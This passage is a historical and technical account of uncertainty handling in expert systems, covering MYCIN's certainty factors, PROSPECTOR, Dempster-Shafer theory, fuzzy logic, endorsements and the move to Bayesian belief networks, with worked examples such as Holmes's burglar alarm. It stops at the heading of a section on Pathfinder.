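Many people had already discovered the underlying method, which is to add the logarithms of likelihood ratios. The philosopher Charles Peirce recommended these logarithms in 1878 as a natural measure of the "weight of evidence", and Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good independently found that they can be added. A measure of how much evidence changes a belief is still useful alongside a probability. For example, GLASGOW DYSPEPSIA, an expert system for stomach complaints, listed the weight of each finding to explain its conclusions to doctors.

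### Why uncertain rules are not modular

Designers liked if-then rules because they could add or delete one without rewriting the others. In *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, Heckerman and Horvitz (1988) call this convenience syntactic modularity. They distinguish it from semantic modularity, which means that a rule remains true whatever other rules the program contains. Logical rules have both. For example, if two lines are parallel, they do not meet, regardless of how someone learned that they are parallel or what else that person knows.

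Uncertain rules usually have only the first. Suppose Holmes remembers that an earthquake can set off his alarm, and then hears on the radio that there has been one. The program has a rule from the newscast to an earthquake with a factor of 0.9998, one from an earthquake to the alarm with 0.95, and one from the alarm to a burglary with 0.99. Multiplied along the chain, they give

0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.99 ≈ 0.94

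So news of an earthquake, with no telephone call at all, counts as strong evidence that someone has broken into Holmes's house.

If the neighbours have also called, the newscast about the earthquake raises the certainty factor for a burglary from 0.94 to 0.99. It should fall, because the earthquake explains why the alarm is ringing. Heckerman's probabilities for the story include a prior of 1 in 10,000 for a burglary. With those probabilities, the two calls raise the chance of a burglary to about 0.16%, and the newscast lowers it to about 0.06%.

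The newscast should lower Holmes's belief in a burglary only if there is an alarm to explain. The obvious repair, a rule that an earthquake counts against a burglary with a factor of, say, −0.7, would lower his belief even if nobody had telephoned.

A rule writer can get the right answers by writing a separate rule for each combination of observations, such as both calls and a newscast, or one call and no newscast. But each new yes-or-no observation can double the number of rules. *On the Expressiveness of Rule-based Systems for Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Heckerman and Horvitz, 1987) gives the example of Holmes realising that it is April Fools' Day and that his neighbour may be playing a trick. The date affects only how much to trust the telephone call, yet the rule writer would have to write every rule twice.

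Evidence from a shared source causes a different error. In an example that Heckerman takes from Max Henrion, a researcher on decision analysis, radio, television and newspaper reports all say that thousands of people have died after the Chernobyl nuclear accident. If each report has a certainty factor of 0.6, MYCIN's formula combines them into 0.94. But if the three news organisations all relied on the same telephone interview, the reports together are little stronger evidence than one of them, and the factor should stay near 0.6. The formula still gives 0.94 because the rules don't record where the reports came from.

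Doctors meet the same problem when several findings result from one underlying process. Merging such findings, as Warner's team did and Shortliffe advised, works only if whoever writes the rules notices the connection. In a program with hundreds of rules written by several people, someone has to check each new rule against all the old ones, which modularity was supposed to make unnecessary.

*Modular Belief Updates and Confusion about Measures of Certainty in Artificial Intelligence* (1985) finds the same implicit assumption in MYCIN and in INTERNIST-1, a program for diagnosis in internal medicine. Heckerman attributes the difficulty to the causes that an uncertain rule leaves out. A burglary sometimes fails to trigger an alarm because of a cut wire, a dead battery or some other cause that nobody has listed, and the rule's author sums up all of these in one number. Two rules may depend on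 the same hidden cause, but nobody can tell that from their numbers.

### Stronger assumptions than simple Bayes

Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted to avoid the unrealistic independence assumptions of programs like Warner's, and in one respect they succeeded. Watson's and Mrs. Gibbons's calls are not independent given a burglary, since the same ringing alarm prompts both, and the rules allow for this by making "alarm" an intermediate step. A simple Bayesian program that links both calls directly to "burglary" would count them as independent evidence.

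When there are three or more competing hypotheses, MYCIN's formula needs a stronger assumption than Warner's program did. Warner assumed that findings were independent among patients with each disease. MYCIN's formula is correct only if findings are also independent among patients without the disease, who are a mixture of people with different diseases.

Heckerman and Horvitz illustrate this with three jars of jelly beans. The first holds one black and one white bean, the second two white, and the third two black. Someone picks a jar at random, draws a bean, puts it back and draws again. Once the jar is known, the colour of the first bean doesn't help predict the colour of the second, so the simple Bayesian assumption holds exactly.

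A black bean has a probability of one half whether it comes from the first jar or from one of the other two, since one of those always gives black and the other never does. The likelihood ratio for the first jar is therefore 1, and the certainty factor is 0. The same is true of a white bean. If the two draws are white and then black, MYCIN's formula combines 0 and 0 into 0, but the draws have proved that the jar is the first, because neither of the others contains both colours. Bayes' theorem with Warner's assumption gives the first jar a probability of 100%. MYCIN would correctly rule out the second and third jars, but its certainty factor for the first would still be 0, as it was before the draws.

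*Independence and Bayesian Updating Methods* (Johnson, 1985) proved how general the problem is. Suppose exactly one of three or more hypotheses is true, and the pieces of evidence are independent of one another both given each hypothesis and given its negation. Then at most one piece of evidence can change the probability of any given hypothesis. An earlier paper by Edwin Pednault and colleagues had claimed that no evidence could change any of the probabilities, but the philosopher Clark Glymour found a counterexample. Johnson's corrected result is still severe, because combining formulas are meant to let several pieces of evidence bear on one hypothesis.

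His explanation uses two instruments, such as thermometers, that measure the same quantity with independent errors. If the true temperature is known to be 20 degrees, one reading doesn't help predict the other. But if we know only that the temperature is not 20 degrees, a reading of 30 on one makes a reading near 30 on the other much more likely. Identifying an organism is a problem of this kind, with many possible answers instead of two.

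The theorem shows that a program's numbers cannot all be exactly right, but not how wrong they will be. Approximate numbers may still be good enough for choosing an antibiotic. Experiments are needed to measure the errors, and the best evidence comes from a program that started from probability and kept MYCIN's modular rules.

### PROSPECTOR as a test case

*Subjective Bayesian Methods For Rule-Based Inference Systems* (Duda, Hart and Nilsson, 1976) described the method behind PROSPECTOR, an expert system that helped geologists judge how likely a site was to contain mineral deposits. PROSPECTOR started with prior probabilities for its hypotheses and updated them using odds and likelihood ratios. Like MYCIN, it stored its knowledge as separate links from evidence to conclusions, and it relied on experts' judgments because there were too few records to estimate probabilities by counting.

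Experts who supply this many probabilities usually contradict themselves. Suppose a geologist says that a certain rock type is present at 30% of sites, that a deposit has a probability of 80% where the rock is present and 10% where it is absent, and that the overall prior for a deposit is 20%. The first three numbers imply a prior of

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

A program that used this sum would raise the probability of a deposit from 20% to 31% before anyone had examined the site.

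PROSPECTOR avoided this by drawing two straight lines between the expert's own figures. The deposit's probability was 10% if the rock was certainly absent and 80% if it was certainly present. It stayed at 20% if the program had learned nothing about the rock, whose probability was then still 30%. For a rock probability of 65%, halfway between 30% and 100%, the program gave the deposit a probability of 50%, halfway between 20% and 80%. This method no longer followed strictly from probability theory, but it ensured that the deposit's probability didn't change when the program had learned nothing new about the rock.

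PROSPECTOR avoided several of MYCIN's faults by starting from prior probabilities. It could rank hypotheses by probability, so Adams's reversal did not arise. A likelihood ratio of 20 could not be mistaken for a probability of 95%. It also had a separate number for the absence of evidence, which MYCIN lacked.

PROSPECTOR only partly avoided MYCIN's problem of weak rules piling up. MYCIN's developers wrote that PROSPECTOR did not have the problem because likelihood ratios have no upper limit. But ten ratios of 1.43 still multiply to more than 35, and that result is wrong if the ten findings repeat the same information. PROSPECTOR's advantage is that a low prior keeps the final probability low when the evidence is modest.

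PROSPECTOR handled dependence no better than MYCIN. It multiplied the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence as if they were independent, so it too would have counted the three Chernobyl reports separately. For conditions joined by "and" or "or", it took the lowest or highest probability, much as MYCIN did with certainty factors. Johnson's theorem was about PROSPECTOR's updating method, which its designers had worked out for a single hypothesis and its negation. He thought it was clearly a mistake to extend both independence assumptions to a longer list of competing hypotheses.

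Yadrick, Perrin and colleagues measured the errors in *Evaluation of Uncertain Inference Models I* (1986), using 800 small computer-generated problems, each with two pieces of evidence and one conclusion. For each problem, they varied how certain the evidence was and compared PROSPECTOR's answers with the correct ones. They knew every probability exactly, so any error came from PROSPECTOR's method rather than an expert's guesses.

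They first removed the problems in which the evidence interacted in ways PROSPECTOR could not represent, such as two findings that each support a conclusion but together count against it. On these the error was often more than 50 percentage points. Only 139 of the 800 problems remained. On those, PROSPECTOR did well:

| Evidence | Problems | Average error | Average of each problem's largest error |
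|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 66 | 1.4 points | 5.5 points |
| Associated | 73 | 2.2 points | 8.3 points |

Errors of this size would rarely matter to a geologist whose own estimates could easily be off by ten points. But the averages come from problems selected to suit the method. In many of these problems the evidence hardly affected the conclusion, and PROSPECTOR was most accurate on them. Its errors grew as the evidence became stronger. In one example, rare evidence pointed strongly to a rare conclusion, and the answers were very inaccurate over a wide range of inputs. Yadrick and colleagues found evidence of this kind in published mineral models. Each problem also had only two pieces of evidence, so the test could not show what happens when ten correlated findings support one conclusion.

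Using real probabilities cleared up what the numbers meant, but it did not make the rules modular. That required a way to record which facts depended on which others, and belief networks later provided one.

### The developers' replies

MYCIN's developers accepted most of this criticism. In January 1976, before Adams's article appeared in print, Shortliffe made several of the same points in an internal memo he wrote with help from the medical student Dana Ludwig. The alternative he favoured in the memo resembled the method that Duda's group was developing for PROSPECTOR at about the same time. The MYCIN team later reprinted Adams's article in their book on the system and wrote that it correctly specified the assumptions behind the model. Heckerman and Horvitz note that Buchanan and Shortliffe also conceded, in the book's closing remarks, that many of MYCIN's rules were not modular in the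 stronger sense.

MYCIN's developers defended certainty factors on the grounds that the program worked. Adams agreed, and credited MYCIN's short chains of reasoning and simple hypotheses, but he expected that the model could not do as well in many other fields. The developers added that if MYCIN had needed to name a single best diagnosis, there would have been reason to doubt that the one with the highest certainty factor was correct. They could also point to other successes, including several systems built with EMYCIN and a Rutgers University program called IRIS that diagnosed glaucoma.

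The lack of modularity caused more trouble as programs grew. In his 1999 retrospective, Wyatt writes that a rule's contribution in a large system depended critically on which other rules were present, and that the effect of its certainty factor was especially hard to predict. He reports that the resulting maintenance problems led to growing disillusionment with if-then rules for representing knowledge.

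## Attempts to separate ignorance from disbelief

A probability of 0.5 for heads can rest on a thousand tosses of a coin or on no information. During the 1970s and 1980s, several researchers argued that a program should distinguish these two states and that a single probability cannot represent the difference. Certainty factors had not solved the problem, since a factor of 0 was also ambiguous.

Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, state the complaint precisely. A doctor who knows only that a patient has one of three diseases cannot say whether it is the first, or whether it is one of the first two. If she gives each disease a probability of 1/3, the first statement gets 1/3 and the second gets 2/3, and no other choice of probabilities makes all the statements she cannot settle equally likely. The probabilities also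 depend on how she lists the diseases. If she splits the first disease into two subtypes and gives all four entries the same probability, the first disease rises to 1/2, although she has learned nothing about the patient. This second objection is stronger, since it is reasonable to think the patient is more likely to have one of two diseases than the first alone.

### Belief and plausibility

The statistician Arthur Dempster worked out the mathematics of the best-known alternative in the 1960s, and Glenn Shafer developed it into a general theory of evidence in a 1976 book. Dempster-Shafer theory starts from a list of possible answers, exactly one of which must be true. Shafer called this list the frame of discernment.

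For each piece of evidence, the program divides a total mass of 1 among sets of possible answers. If a patient has flu, a cold or pneumonia, and a test supports flu to a degree of 0.6, the program puts 0.6 on flu and the other 0.4 on the set of all three illnesses. That 0.4 counts neither for nor against flu, whereas in probability theory it would have to go to "not flu".

The masses give two numbers for any answer or set of answers A:

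belief in A = the total mass on A and on sets that lie entirely within A

plausibility of A = 1 − belief in "not A"

Flu has a belief of 0.6 and a plausibility of 1, because no evidence counts against it. Pneumonia has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.4. If the doctor has no evidence, all the mass stays on the full set of three illnesses, and each illness has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. For a well-tested coin, the belief and plausibility of heads would both be close to 0.5.

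In *The Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, Gordon and Shortliffe (1984) valued the theory mainly because it lets evidence support a group of diseases without favouring any member of it. In their example, a patient's jaundice has four possible causes: hepatitis, cirrhosis, gallstones and pancreatic cancer. One finding points to a problem inside the liver, so it supports the pair "hepatitis or cirrhosis" to degree 0.6. Another counts against hepatitis, so it supports the other three diseases, as a group, to degree 0.7.

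Dempster's rule combines the two findings. It multiplies each mass from the first by each mass from the second, and gives the product to whatever answers the two sets share:

| | Not hepatitis (0.7) | Whole frame (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Hepatitis or cirrhosis (0.6) | Cirrhosis: 0.42 | Hepatitis or cirrhosis: 0.18 |
| Whole frame (0.4) | Not hepatitis: 0.28 | Whole frame: 0.12 |

Neither finding singled out cirrhosis, but together they support it to a degree of 0.42.

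A third finding supports hepatitis to a degree of 0.8. Some of the new products pair sets that have nothing in common, such as "hepatitis" and "cirrhosis", and these products add up to 0.56. Dempster's rule discards them and divides the rest by 0.44, so that the masses again add up to 1. Hepatitis then has a belief of about 0.55 and a plausibility of 0.68. Most of the later argument about the theory concerned this practice of discarding the conflict and rescaling what remains.

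### The proposal for MYCIN

Gordon and Shortliffe proposed using Dempster's rule in MYCIN while keeping the numbers already in its rules. A certainty factor of 0.7 for an organism would become a mass of 0.7 on that organism and 0.3 on the whole frame. A factor of −0.7 would put 0.7 on all the other organisms together.

When two rules support the same organism, MYCIN's formula and Dempster's rule give the same result. Strengths of 0.4 and 0.7, for example, combine to 0.82. Gordon and Shortliffe trace this formula to a 1713 work by Jakob Bernoulli. The methods differ when evidence conflicts. If one rule supports *Pseudomonas* with 0.4 and another opposes it with 0.8, MYCIN's formula gives −0.67. Dempster's rule retains some of the support, with a belief of 0.12 and a plausibility of 0.29. If the rules for and against both have a strength of 0.8, MYCIN gives 0, as if it had no evidence. Dempster's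 rule gives each side a belief of 0.44 and leaves only 0.11 uncommitted, so it would have let the program distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

The theory also suited the way doctors think about infections. A finding may suggest the family Enterobacteriaceae without indicating which member is present, and that is often enough to choose a drug. MYCIN's rules had to spread such evidence over a list of organisms, using factors that Gordon and Shortliffe admit were based more on guesswork than on data.

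They had not implemented the proposal when they published it, and the cost of computation was a serious obstacle. A frame with 30 organisms has more than a billion subsets. A shortcut devised by another researcher, Barnett, made the work grow only in proportion to the number of organisms, but it required every rule to be for or against a single organism. The affordable version therefore left out the families of organisms that had made the theory attractive. (Shafer and a colleague, Logan, later found an efficient method for hierarchies of this kind.)

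Dempster's rule also didn't correct for repeated evidence. Like MYCIN, it treats the three Chernobyl reports of 0.6 as independent and combines them into 0.94. Dubois and Prade show a related failure with rules that have exceptions. Suppose a program has one rule that birds fly and another that penguins don't, each with a strength of 0.9. Given that Tweety is a penguin, and therefore a bird, the program should conclude that Tweety probably can't fly. But if it encodes each rule as a separate piece of evidence, Dempster's rule gives "flies" and "does not fly" the same belief, about 0.47.

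### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the computer scientist who founded fuzzy logic. In his example, two doctors examine a patient and agree that the cause must be meningitis, concussion or a brain tumour. The first puts 0.99 on meningitis, the second puts 0.99 on concussion, and each puts the remaining 0.01 on a tumour.

*Resolving Zadeh's Paradox* (2025) sets out the arithmetic. The only answer on which the doctors overlap is the tumour, with a product of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. All the other products conflict, and they add up to 0.9999. Dempster's rule discards them and divides by what remains:

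0.0001 / (1 − 0.9999) = 1

The program now assigns a belief of 1 to a tumour, which both doctors thought very unlikely. *DSmT*, a paper by critics of the rule, points out that the answer would still be 1 however small a chance each doctor had given the tumour, even one in a million.

Defenders reply that Dempster's rule is meant for fully reliable sources, as *Reasoning with belief functions over Belnap–Dunn logic* (2022) explains. On that assumption the answer is correct. The first doctor ruled out concussion by giving it zero weight, and the second did the same with meningitis. If neither doctor can be wrong, only the tumour is left. Probability theory gives the same result if the doctors' opinions are treated as independent evidence and the priors are equal, because zero times anything is zero, so the example is a poor reason to prefer probability to belief functions.

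Real doctors can be wrong, so an analyst can discount their opinions before combining them. If the analyst trusts each doctor only 90%, a tenth of each doctor's mass moves to the whole frame. Dempster's rule then gives meningitis and concussion a belief of 0.47 each and the tumour 0.01, which is a sensible summary of the disagreement, but someone has to supply the 90% figure. Another common reply is to check how much the sources conflict before accepting the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that the theory provides no way to decide in advance how much conflict is too much.

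A different version of the rule skips the division and keeps the 0.9999 as a measure of contradiction. In a hospital that number would probably be the most useful output, since it would prompt someone to ask why two doctors disagree so completely, but the division hides it. The dispute continues, and *Resolving Zadeh's Paradox*, from December 2025, proposes replacing Dempster's rule with a different calculus called possibility theory.

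### Fuzzy logic and vague words

Fuzzy logic measures how well something fits a vague term. A man known to be 180 centimetres tall might fit the word "tall" to a degree of 0.7. Dubois and Prade warn against confusing this degree of fit with uncertainty. If someone does not know whether a bottle is full or empty, it does not follow that the bottle is half full.

In *Is Probability Theory Sufficient for Dealing with Uncertainty in AI*, Zadeh (1985) argued that ordinary probability methods could not answer questions such as how likely it is that Mary is "not very young". The question involves the meaning of "not very young" as well as Mary's age, and fuzzy logic offers one way to represent that meaning.

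Fuzzy degrees can give wrong results when a program uses them as degrees of belief. For two statements joined by "and", fuzzy logic usually takes the lower of the two degrees. Before the toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" would each get 0.5, so "heads and tails" would also get 0.5, although it cannot happen. The belief in a combined statement depends on how its parts are related, and two separate numbers don't contain that information. MYCIN and PROSPECTOR also took the lowest value when a rule had several conditions joined by "and".

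### Reasons instead of numbers

Paul Cohen, at the University of Massachusetts, thought a program should record why it was uncertain. He called the recorded reasons endorsements. For example, a program might record that a sensor is sometimes faulty, that a second source confirms a conclusion, or that a rule may be too restrictive.

Knowing the reason can help decide what to do. *Theory of Endorsement and Reasoning with Uncertainty* (Cohen, David and colleagues, 1987) gives the example of a patient whose chest pain could come from angina or from a spasm of the oesophagus. The physician investigates angina first because it is more dangerous, whether or not it is more likely. The quality of evidence needed also depends on what it is used for. A used-car salesman's word may be good enough evidence of last night's football score but not of the condition of a car he is selling.

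Cohen's first program, SOLOMON, applied this idea to rules about investments. Each conclusion inherited all the endorsements of the facts behind it, so after a few steps the program had long lists of reasons, many irrelevant. A second program, HMMM, was designed to infer which plan a computer user was following. Suppose one plan consists of steps A, B and C, another of B, D and E, and the user does A, B and D. The user may have done A by mistake and then started the second plan. HMMM attached a "could be a mistake" endorsement to each step and erased it if the next step continued the same plan.

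Cohen and colleagues found this too crude, because a second step should reduce the suspicion of a mistake without removing it. They gave the endorsements numerical weights, which brought back the kind of number they had hoped to avoid. They report that the work stalled over where endorsements come from and what they mean. A person can understand a label such as "could be a mistake", but in the program its meaning depends entirely on the rules for combining it with other labels.

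They also accepted that some problems need numbers. Searchers looking for an aircraft that has crashed in a jungle should start with the map squares where it is most likely to be, and a list of reasons doesn't rank the squares.

Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, proposed a related method. He suspected that an expert who gives a rule a strength of 0.3 often has many exceptions in mind, and he wanted the program to store those exceptions. This takes more work at the start, but Doyle argued that developers of numerical systems do the same work later, when they correct the program's mistakes case by case. He had no complete answer for probabilities that come from measurement and cannot be broken into exceptions.

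### The case for probability alone

By 1985 supporters of probability were a minority in AI. The researcher Parsons later wrote that they held the first conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence that year because they felt the field was not giving them a fair hearing. Most of their colleagues believed that probability required too much data and computation.

Cheeseman's *In Defense of Probability* (1985) argued that all the new schemes were unnecessary. He thought their inventors had wrongly treated probability as a frequency, which would require records of many similar cases. He defined it as a measure of belief given particular evidence, so a doctor can state a probability for a combination of symptoms that nobody has seen before.

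Cheeseman also answered the physicians who accepted 0.7 for streptococcus but rejected 0.3 for its negation, by comparing each probability with its prior. If the prior for streptococcus is 0.01, the findings raise it to 0.7 and lower "not streptococcus" from 0.99 to 0.3. Both changes show that the findings support streptococcus. For vague terms, he proposed describing a typical member of a category and asking how probable an object's features would be if the object belonged to that category.

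A more formal argument came from the physicist Richard Cox, who in 1946 derived the rules of probability from general requirements on any measure of belief. Horvitz, Heckerman and Langlotz (1986), in *A Framework for Comparing Alternative Formalisms for Plausible Reasoning*, brought the result to the attention of AI researchers and listed seven properties that it assumes:

1. Clarity: every statement is precise enough that someone who knew all the facts could say whether it is true.
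2. Scalar continuity: a single real number, which can vary continuously, is necessary and sufficient to express a degree of belief.
3. Completeness: one can assign a degree of belief to any well-defined statement.
4. Context dependency: the belief in a statement can depend on what else one believes.
5. Hypothetical conditioning: the belief in "A and B" is a function of the belief in A and the belief in B if A is true.
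6. Complementarity: the belief in "not A" depends only on the belief in A, and falls as that belief rises.
7. Consistency: logically equivalent statements get the same belief.

Any measure with all seven properties must be probability or a rescaled version of it, such as odds. Choosing another method therefore means giving up at least one of these properties.

| Method | Property it rejects |
|---|---|
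| Fuzzy logic applied to vague events | Clarity |
| Fuzzy degrees used as beliefs | Hypothetical conditioning |
| Dempster-Shafer theory | Completeness, and as a result scalar continuity and complementarity |
| Endorsements | Scalar continuity |
| MYCIN's original certainty factors | No single one: the definition and the combining formula contradict each other |

Horvitz and colleagues did not classify endorsements, but Cohen's refusal to sum up belief in one number clearly conflicts with the second property.

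An example from Shafer illustrates the rejection of completeness. Fred says that the streets are slippery. He speaks truthfully 80% of the time and otherwise says whatever comes into his head. Dempster-Shafer theory gives "slippery" a belief of 0.8 and a plausibility of 1. Probability theory also needs the prior probability that the streets are slippery and the chance that Fred is right when he is careless. Dempster-Shafer theory allows one to say that these two numbers are unavailable.

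But a belief of 0.8 leaves out the prior, so it does not mean that the probability is at least 80%. Suppose Fred is right half the time when he is careless. If the prior for slippery streets is 50%, Bayes' theorem gives 90% after his report, which lies between 0.8 and 1. If the prior is 10%, as it might be on a dry summer day, the theorem gives only 50%.

Cox's argument clarifies the disagreement but does not settle it. Shafer could accept the mathematics and still deny that a person can always supply a number. Davis, in *The Relevance of Proofs of the Rationality of Probability Theory*, adds that such theorems prove only that some probabilistic model exists, which may not be useful. A program's designers still have to find the model and its numbers. The statistician Dennis Lindley made a more practical argument in *The Probability Approach to the Treatment of Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence*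 (1987), challenging supporters of other methods to produce a task that probability could not do better.

### Probabilities about probabilities

Bayesians also have an answer to the complaint about the coin. A program can store a probability distribution over the coin's possible chances of heads, instead of only the 0.5. For an unfamiliar coin the distribution might be flat, with every chance from 0 to 1 equally likely. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, it has a narrow peak around 0.5.

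The distributions for the unfamiliar coin and the tested coin both give a probability of 0.5 for heads on the next toss. But if the next ten tosses all come up heads, the estimate for the unfamiliar coin rises to 0.92, while the estimate for the tested coin rises only to 0.505. Cheeseman uses a similar example of a box that prints digits. The chance that the next digit is a 7 is 0.1 before anyone has seen any output. It is still 0.1 after 10,000 digits in which each appeared equally often, but the standard deviation around it has shrunk to about 0.003.

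He adds that someone who must bet without learning more should make the same decision in both cases. The spread matters when one can look for more evidence first, because it indicates how much that evidence is likely to change the estimate. This reply shows that probability theory can represent weak evidence, and that a program that reports only the 0.5 is at fault for discarding the spread.

The reply leaves out where the distribution comes from. A flat distribution makes definite predictions even when it is meant to express ignorance. For example, it implies that the unfamiliar coin has a 1 in 11 chance of landing heads ten times in a row. Cheeseman argues that knowledge of the real situation usually shows which distribution to use, as when a ship is equally likely to be in any square mile of an ocean. That works well for ships and coins, but Dubois and Prade doubt that people can generally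 put numbers on their uncertainty about a probability, and an expert who hesitates to give one number may not find it easier to give a whole curve. The distribution also does not record the reasons for doubt, as Cohen wanted, or make room for a disease missing from the list. Dempster-Shafer theory cannot make room for one either, since its frame must be complete.

A program can avoid the invented precision by storing only upper and lower limits for each probability. The limits for something completely unknown are 0 and 1. But without added assumptions, the program may conclude very little. In Dubois and Prade's example, it has the rule that birds usually fly and must judge whether a particular red bird flies. Nothing in its information excludes the possibility that red birds are an exception, so the limits are again 0 and 1. The program can give a useful answer only if someone adds a conditional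 independence assumption, namely that a bird's colour is irrelevant to whether it flies.

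## How belief networks replaced certainty factors

A belief network records which facts directly affect which others. This lets a program's designer make reasonable assumptions, such as that a bird's colour has nothing to do with whether it flies, without also making the much less reasonable assumption that all of a patient's symptoms are independent of one another.

A belief network is a graph whose nodes are variables, such as whether an alarm is ringing. An arrow from one node to another means that the first node, called a "parent" of the second, directly affects the second's probability. The arrows cannot form a loop. For each node, the designer supplies a table with the probability of each of its values for every combination of its parents' values.

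In Heckerman's network for the burglar-alarm story, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", from "earthquake" to "newscast", and from "alarm" to each neighbour's call. No arrow runs from "burglary" to Watson's call, because Holmes believes that Watson responds only to the alarm. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, learning about a burglary would not change the chance that Watson calls. The network's missing arrows represent conditional independence assumptions like this one.

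To find the probability of a complete description of the evening, the program multiplies one entry from each table. Suppose there is a burglary but no earthquake and no newscast, the alarm rings, and both neighbours call. The probability is

0.0001 × 0.9997 × 0.9998 × 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.4 ≈ 0.00003

The six variables have 64 possible combinations of values, and the probabilities of these combinations make up the joint probability distribution. The program can work out any other probability involving the variables from this distribution by adding and dividing. Listing the distribution directly would take 63 numbers, since the 64 probabilities must add up to 1, while the network's tables need only 12.

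Listing the probability of every combination of n yes-or-no variables takes 2^n − 1 numbers. A belief network needs at most n × 2^k if no variable has more than k parents. With 30 variables and at most three parents each, that is 240 numbers instead of more than a billion. The network needs fewer numbers only because it leaves arrows out. If every variable has all the earlier ones as parents, the tables again add up to 2^n − 1 numbers.

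### Explaining away the alarm

Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each have a probability of 0.01 on any night, independently of each other, and the alarm sounds exactly when at least one occurs. In 10,000 nights, Holmes should expect 100 burglaries and 100 earthquakes, including one night with both. The alarm therefore sounds on 199 nights, and 100 of those have a burglary. Hearing the alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01 to about 0.50.

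If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the 100 earthquake nights are still possible. One of them has a burglary, so the probability of a burglary returns to 0.01. The earthquake fully accounts for the alarm, so Holmes has no more reason to suspect a burglar than he had before the alarm rang. Researchers call this pattern "explaining away".

The network produces this result without a rule about earthquakes and burglaries. If Holmes knows nothing about the alarm, the same news leaves the probability of a burglary at its initial 0.01. The extra rule that designers might have added to a certainty-factor program would have lowered it even then.

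Networks can also handle the other examples that modular rules could not. For the Chernobyl reports, the designer adds a node for the telephone interview and draws arrows from it to the three news reports, so that the program no longer treats them as separate evidence. To account for April Fools' Day, the designer adds one node with an arrow to Watson's call, which adds three numbers instead of doubling the number of rules.

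### Algorithms for large networks

Adding up the joint distribution directly is impractical for large networks, because the number of combinations doubles with each added variable. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at the University of California, Los Angeles, published a faster method for tree-shaped networks in 1982. He and his student Jin Kim soon extended it to any network with only one path between each pair of nodes.

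In Pearl's method, each node exchanges short messages with the nodes it is linked to. If Watson and Mrs. Gibbons both telephone Holmes, Watson's node sends the alarm node two numbers, 0.8 and 0.4, which are the probabilities of his call with and without a ringing alarm. Mrs. Gibbons's node sends 0.4 and 0.04. The alarm node multiplies the two first numbers together, and the two second numbers, to get 0.32 and 0.016. It then uses its own table to calculate how probable the two calls are with and without a burglary, and sends the results, about 0.305 and 0.019, to the burglary node. Their ratio is 16, which raises the probability of a burglary from 0.01% to about 0.16%.

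A node never sends a neighbour's own evidence back to it, so nothing gets counted twice. This works only if there is a single path between any two nodes. Even two diseases that share two symptoms form a loop, and evidence can travel around the loop and be counted again as if it were new.

The statisticians Steffen Lauritzen and David Spiegelhalter solved this problem in 1988 by grouping variables into overlapping clusters. Their method first links any parents that share a child, then adds more links until every loop of four or more nodes has a shortcut across it. The groups of fully linked nodes become the clusters. The program arranges the clusters in a tree and passes messages between them to compute exact answers. The time and memory required depend mainly on the largest cluster. A cluster of 10 yes-or-no variables needs a table of about a thousand entries, while a cluster of 30 needs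 about a billion.

Some networks inevitably produce large clusters. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in belief networks is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every network would also give fast methods for a large family of problems for which researchers have sought them for decades. In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that approximation is also NP-hard if the program must guarantee an error below some fixed limit smaller than 0.5. A program that always answers 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5, so even a small improvement on that useless answer is hard to guarantee for every network.

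These results partly confirm the early worry that probability required too much computation. But they apply to the worst case, and many practical networks have few enough arrows for exact methods. For the others, designers could use approximations that usually worked but were not guaranteed to.

### Why AI researchers turned to probability

The idea of the network was much older than its use in AI. The geneticist Sewall Wright published a version in 1921, and I. J. Good published another in 1961. The new algorithms made the network usable in expert systems, but researchers also had to be persuaded that the choice of method mattered.

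In *A Framework for Comparing Uncertain Inference Systems to Probability* (1985), Wise and Henrion described a common belief that how a system handled uncertainty hardly affected its results. They could find no experiment that had tested this. The new Uncertainty in AI workshops became the main place to argue about it. Heckerman recalls that at each of the first three workshops, at least one researcher said the choice of method made no significant difference in large practical systems.

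The workshops also brought in people trained in decision analysis, which uses probabilities and preferences to choose between actions. In 1981 the decision analysts Ronald Howard and James Matheson had described the influence diagram, a belief network with added nodes for decisions and for how much the decision maker values each outcome. *From knowledge bases to decision models* (Wellman, Breese and Goldman, 1992) gives the example of an airline that receives a report of smoke from an engine. Replacing the engine is expensive but will probably keep the flight on schedule. Repairing it on the aircraft is cheaper but may fail and cause a delay. The program uses the smoke report to update the probability of each fault, then picks the action with the best expected result. A certainty factor is little use for this because it does not give the probability of a fault.

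Decision analysts had practical experience getting probabilities from experts, and belief networks suited the way experts think. MYCIN's rules ran from symptoms to diseases, but Heckerman cites research by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showing that people are usually more comfortable judging from a cause to its effects. Doctors, for example, would rather estimate how often a disease produces a symptom than how strongly the symptom suggests the disease.

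Probabilities of effects given their causes are also easier to reuse. The sign described earlier, which appears in 90% of ill people and 9% of healthy ones, gives a posterior of about 9% when the prior is 1%, and about 53% when the prior is 10%. A doctor who estimates the posterior directly has to change it whenever the disease becomes more common, while the 90% can stay the same. This stability has limits, since symptom frequencies also varied between hospitals in the Leeds work.

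The people involved later described the change in different ways. In *The Book of Why* (2018), Pearl recalls that he got the idea of passing messages from the psychologist David Rumelhart's model of reading, in which knowledge of letters and knowledge of words inform each other. Shortliffe, who had helped create the certainty-factor model, emphasised continuity when he wrote with Heckerman in 1992. They described the belief network as similar to the older model but firmly grounded in probability, and thought it overcame many of that model's limitations.

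Cox's theorem had given researchers a theoretical argument for probability, but the developers of Pathfinder, an expert system for diagnosing lymph node diseases, were persuaded mainly by how their program performed.

### Pathfinder's comparison of methods

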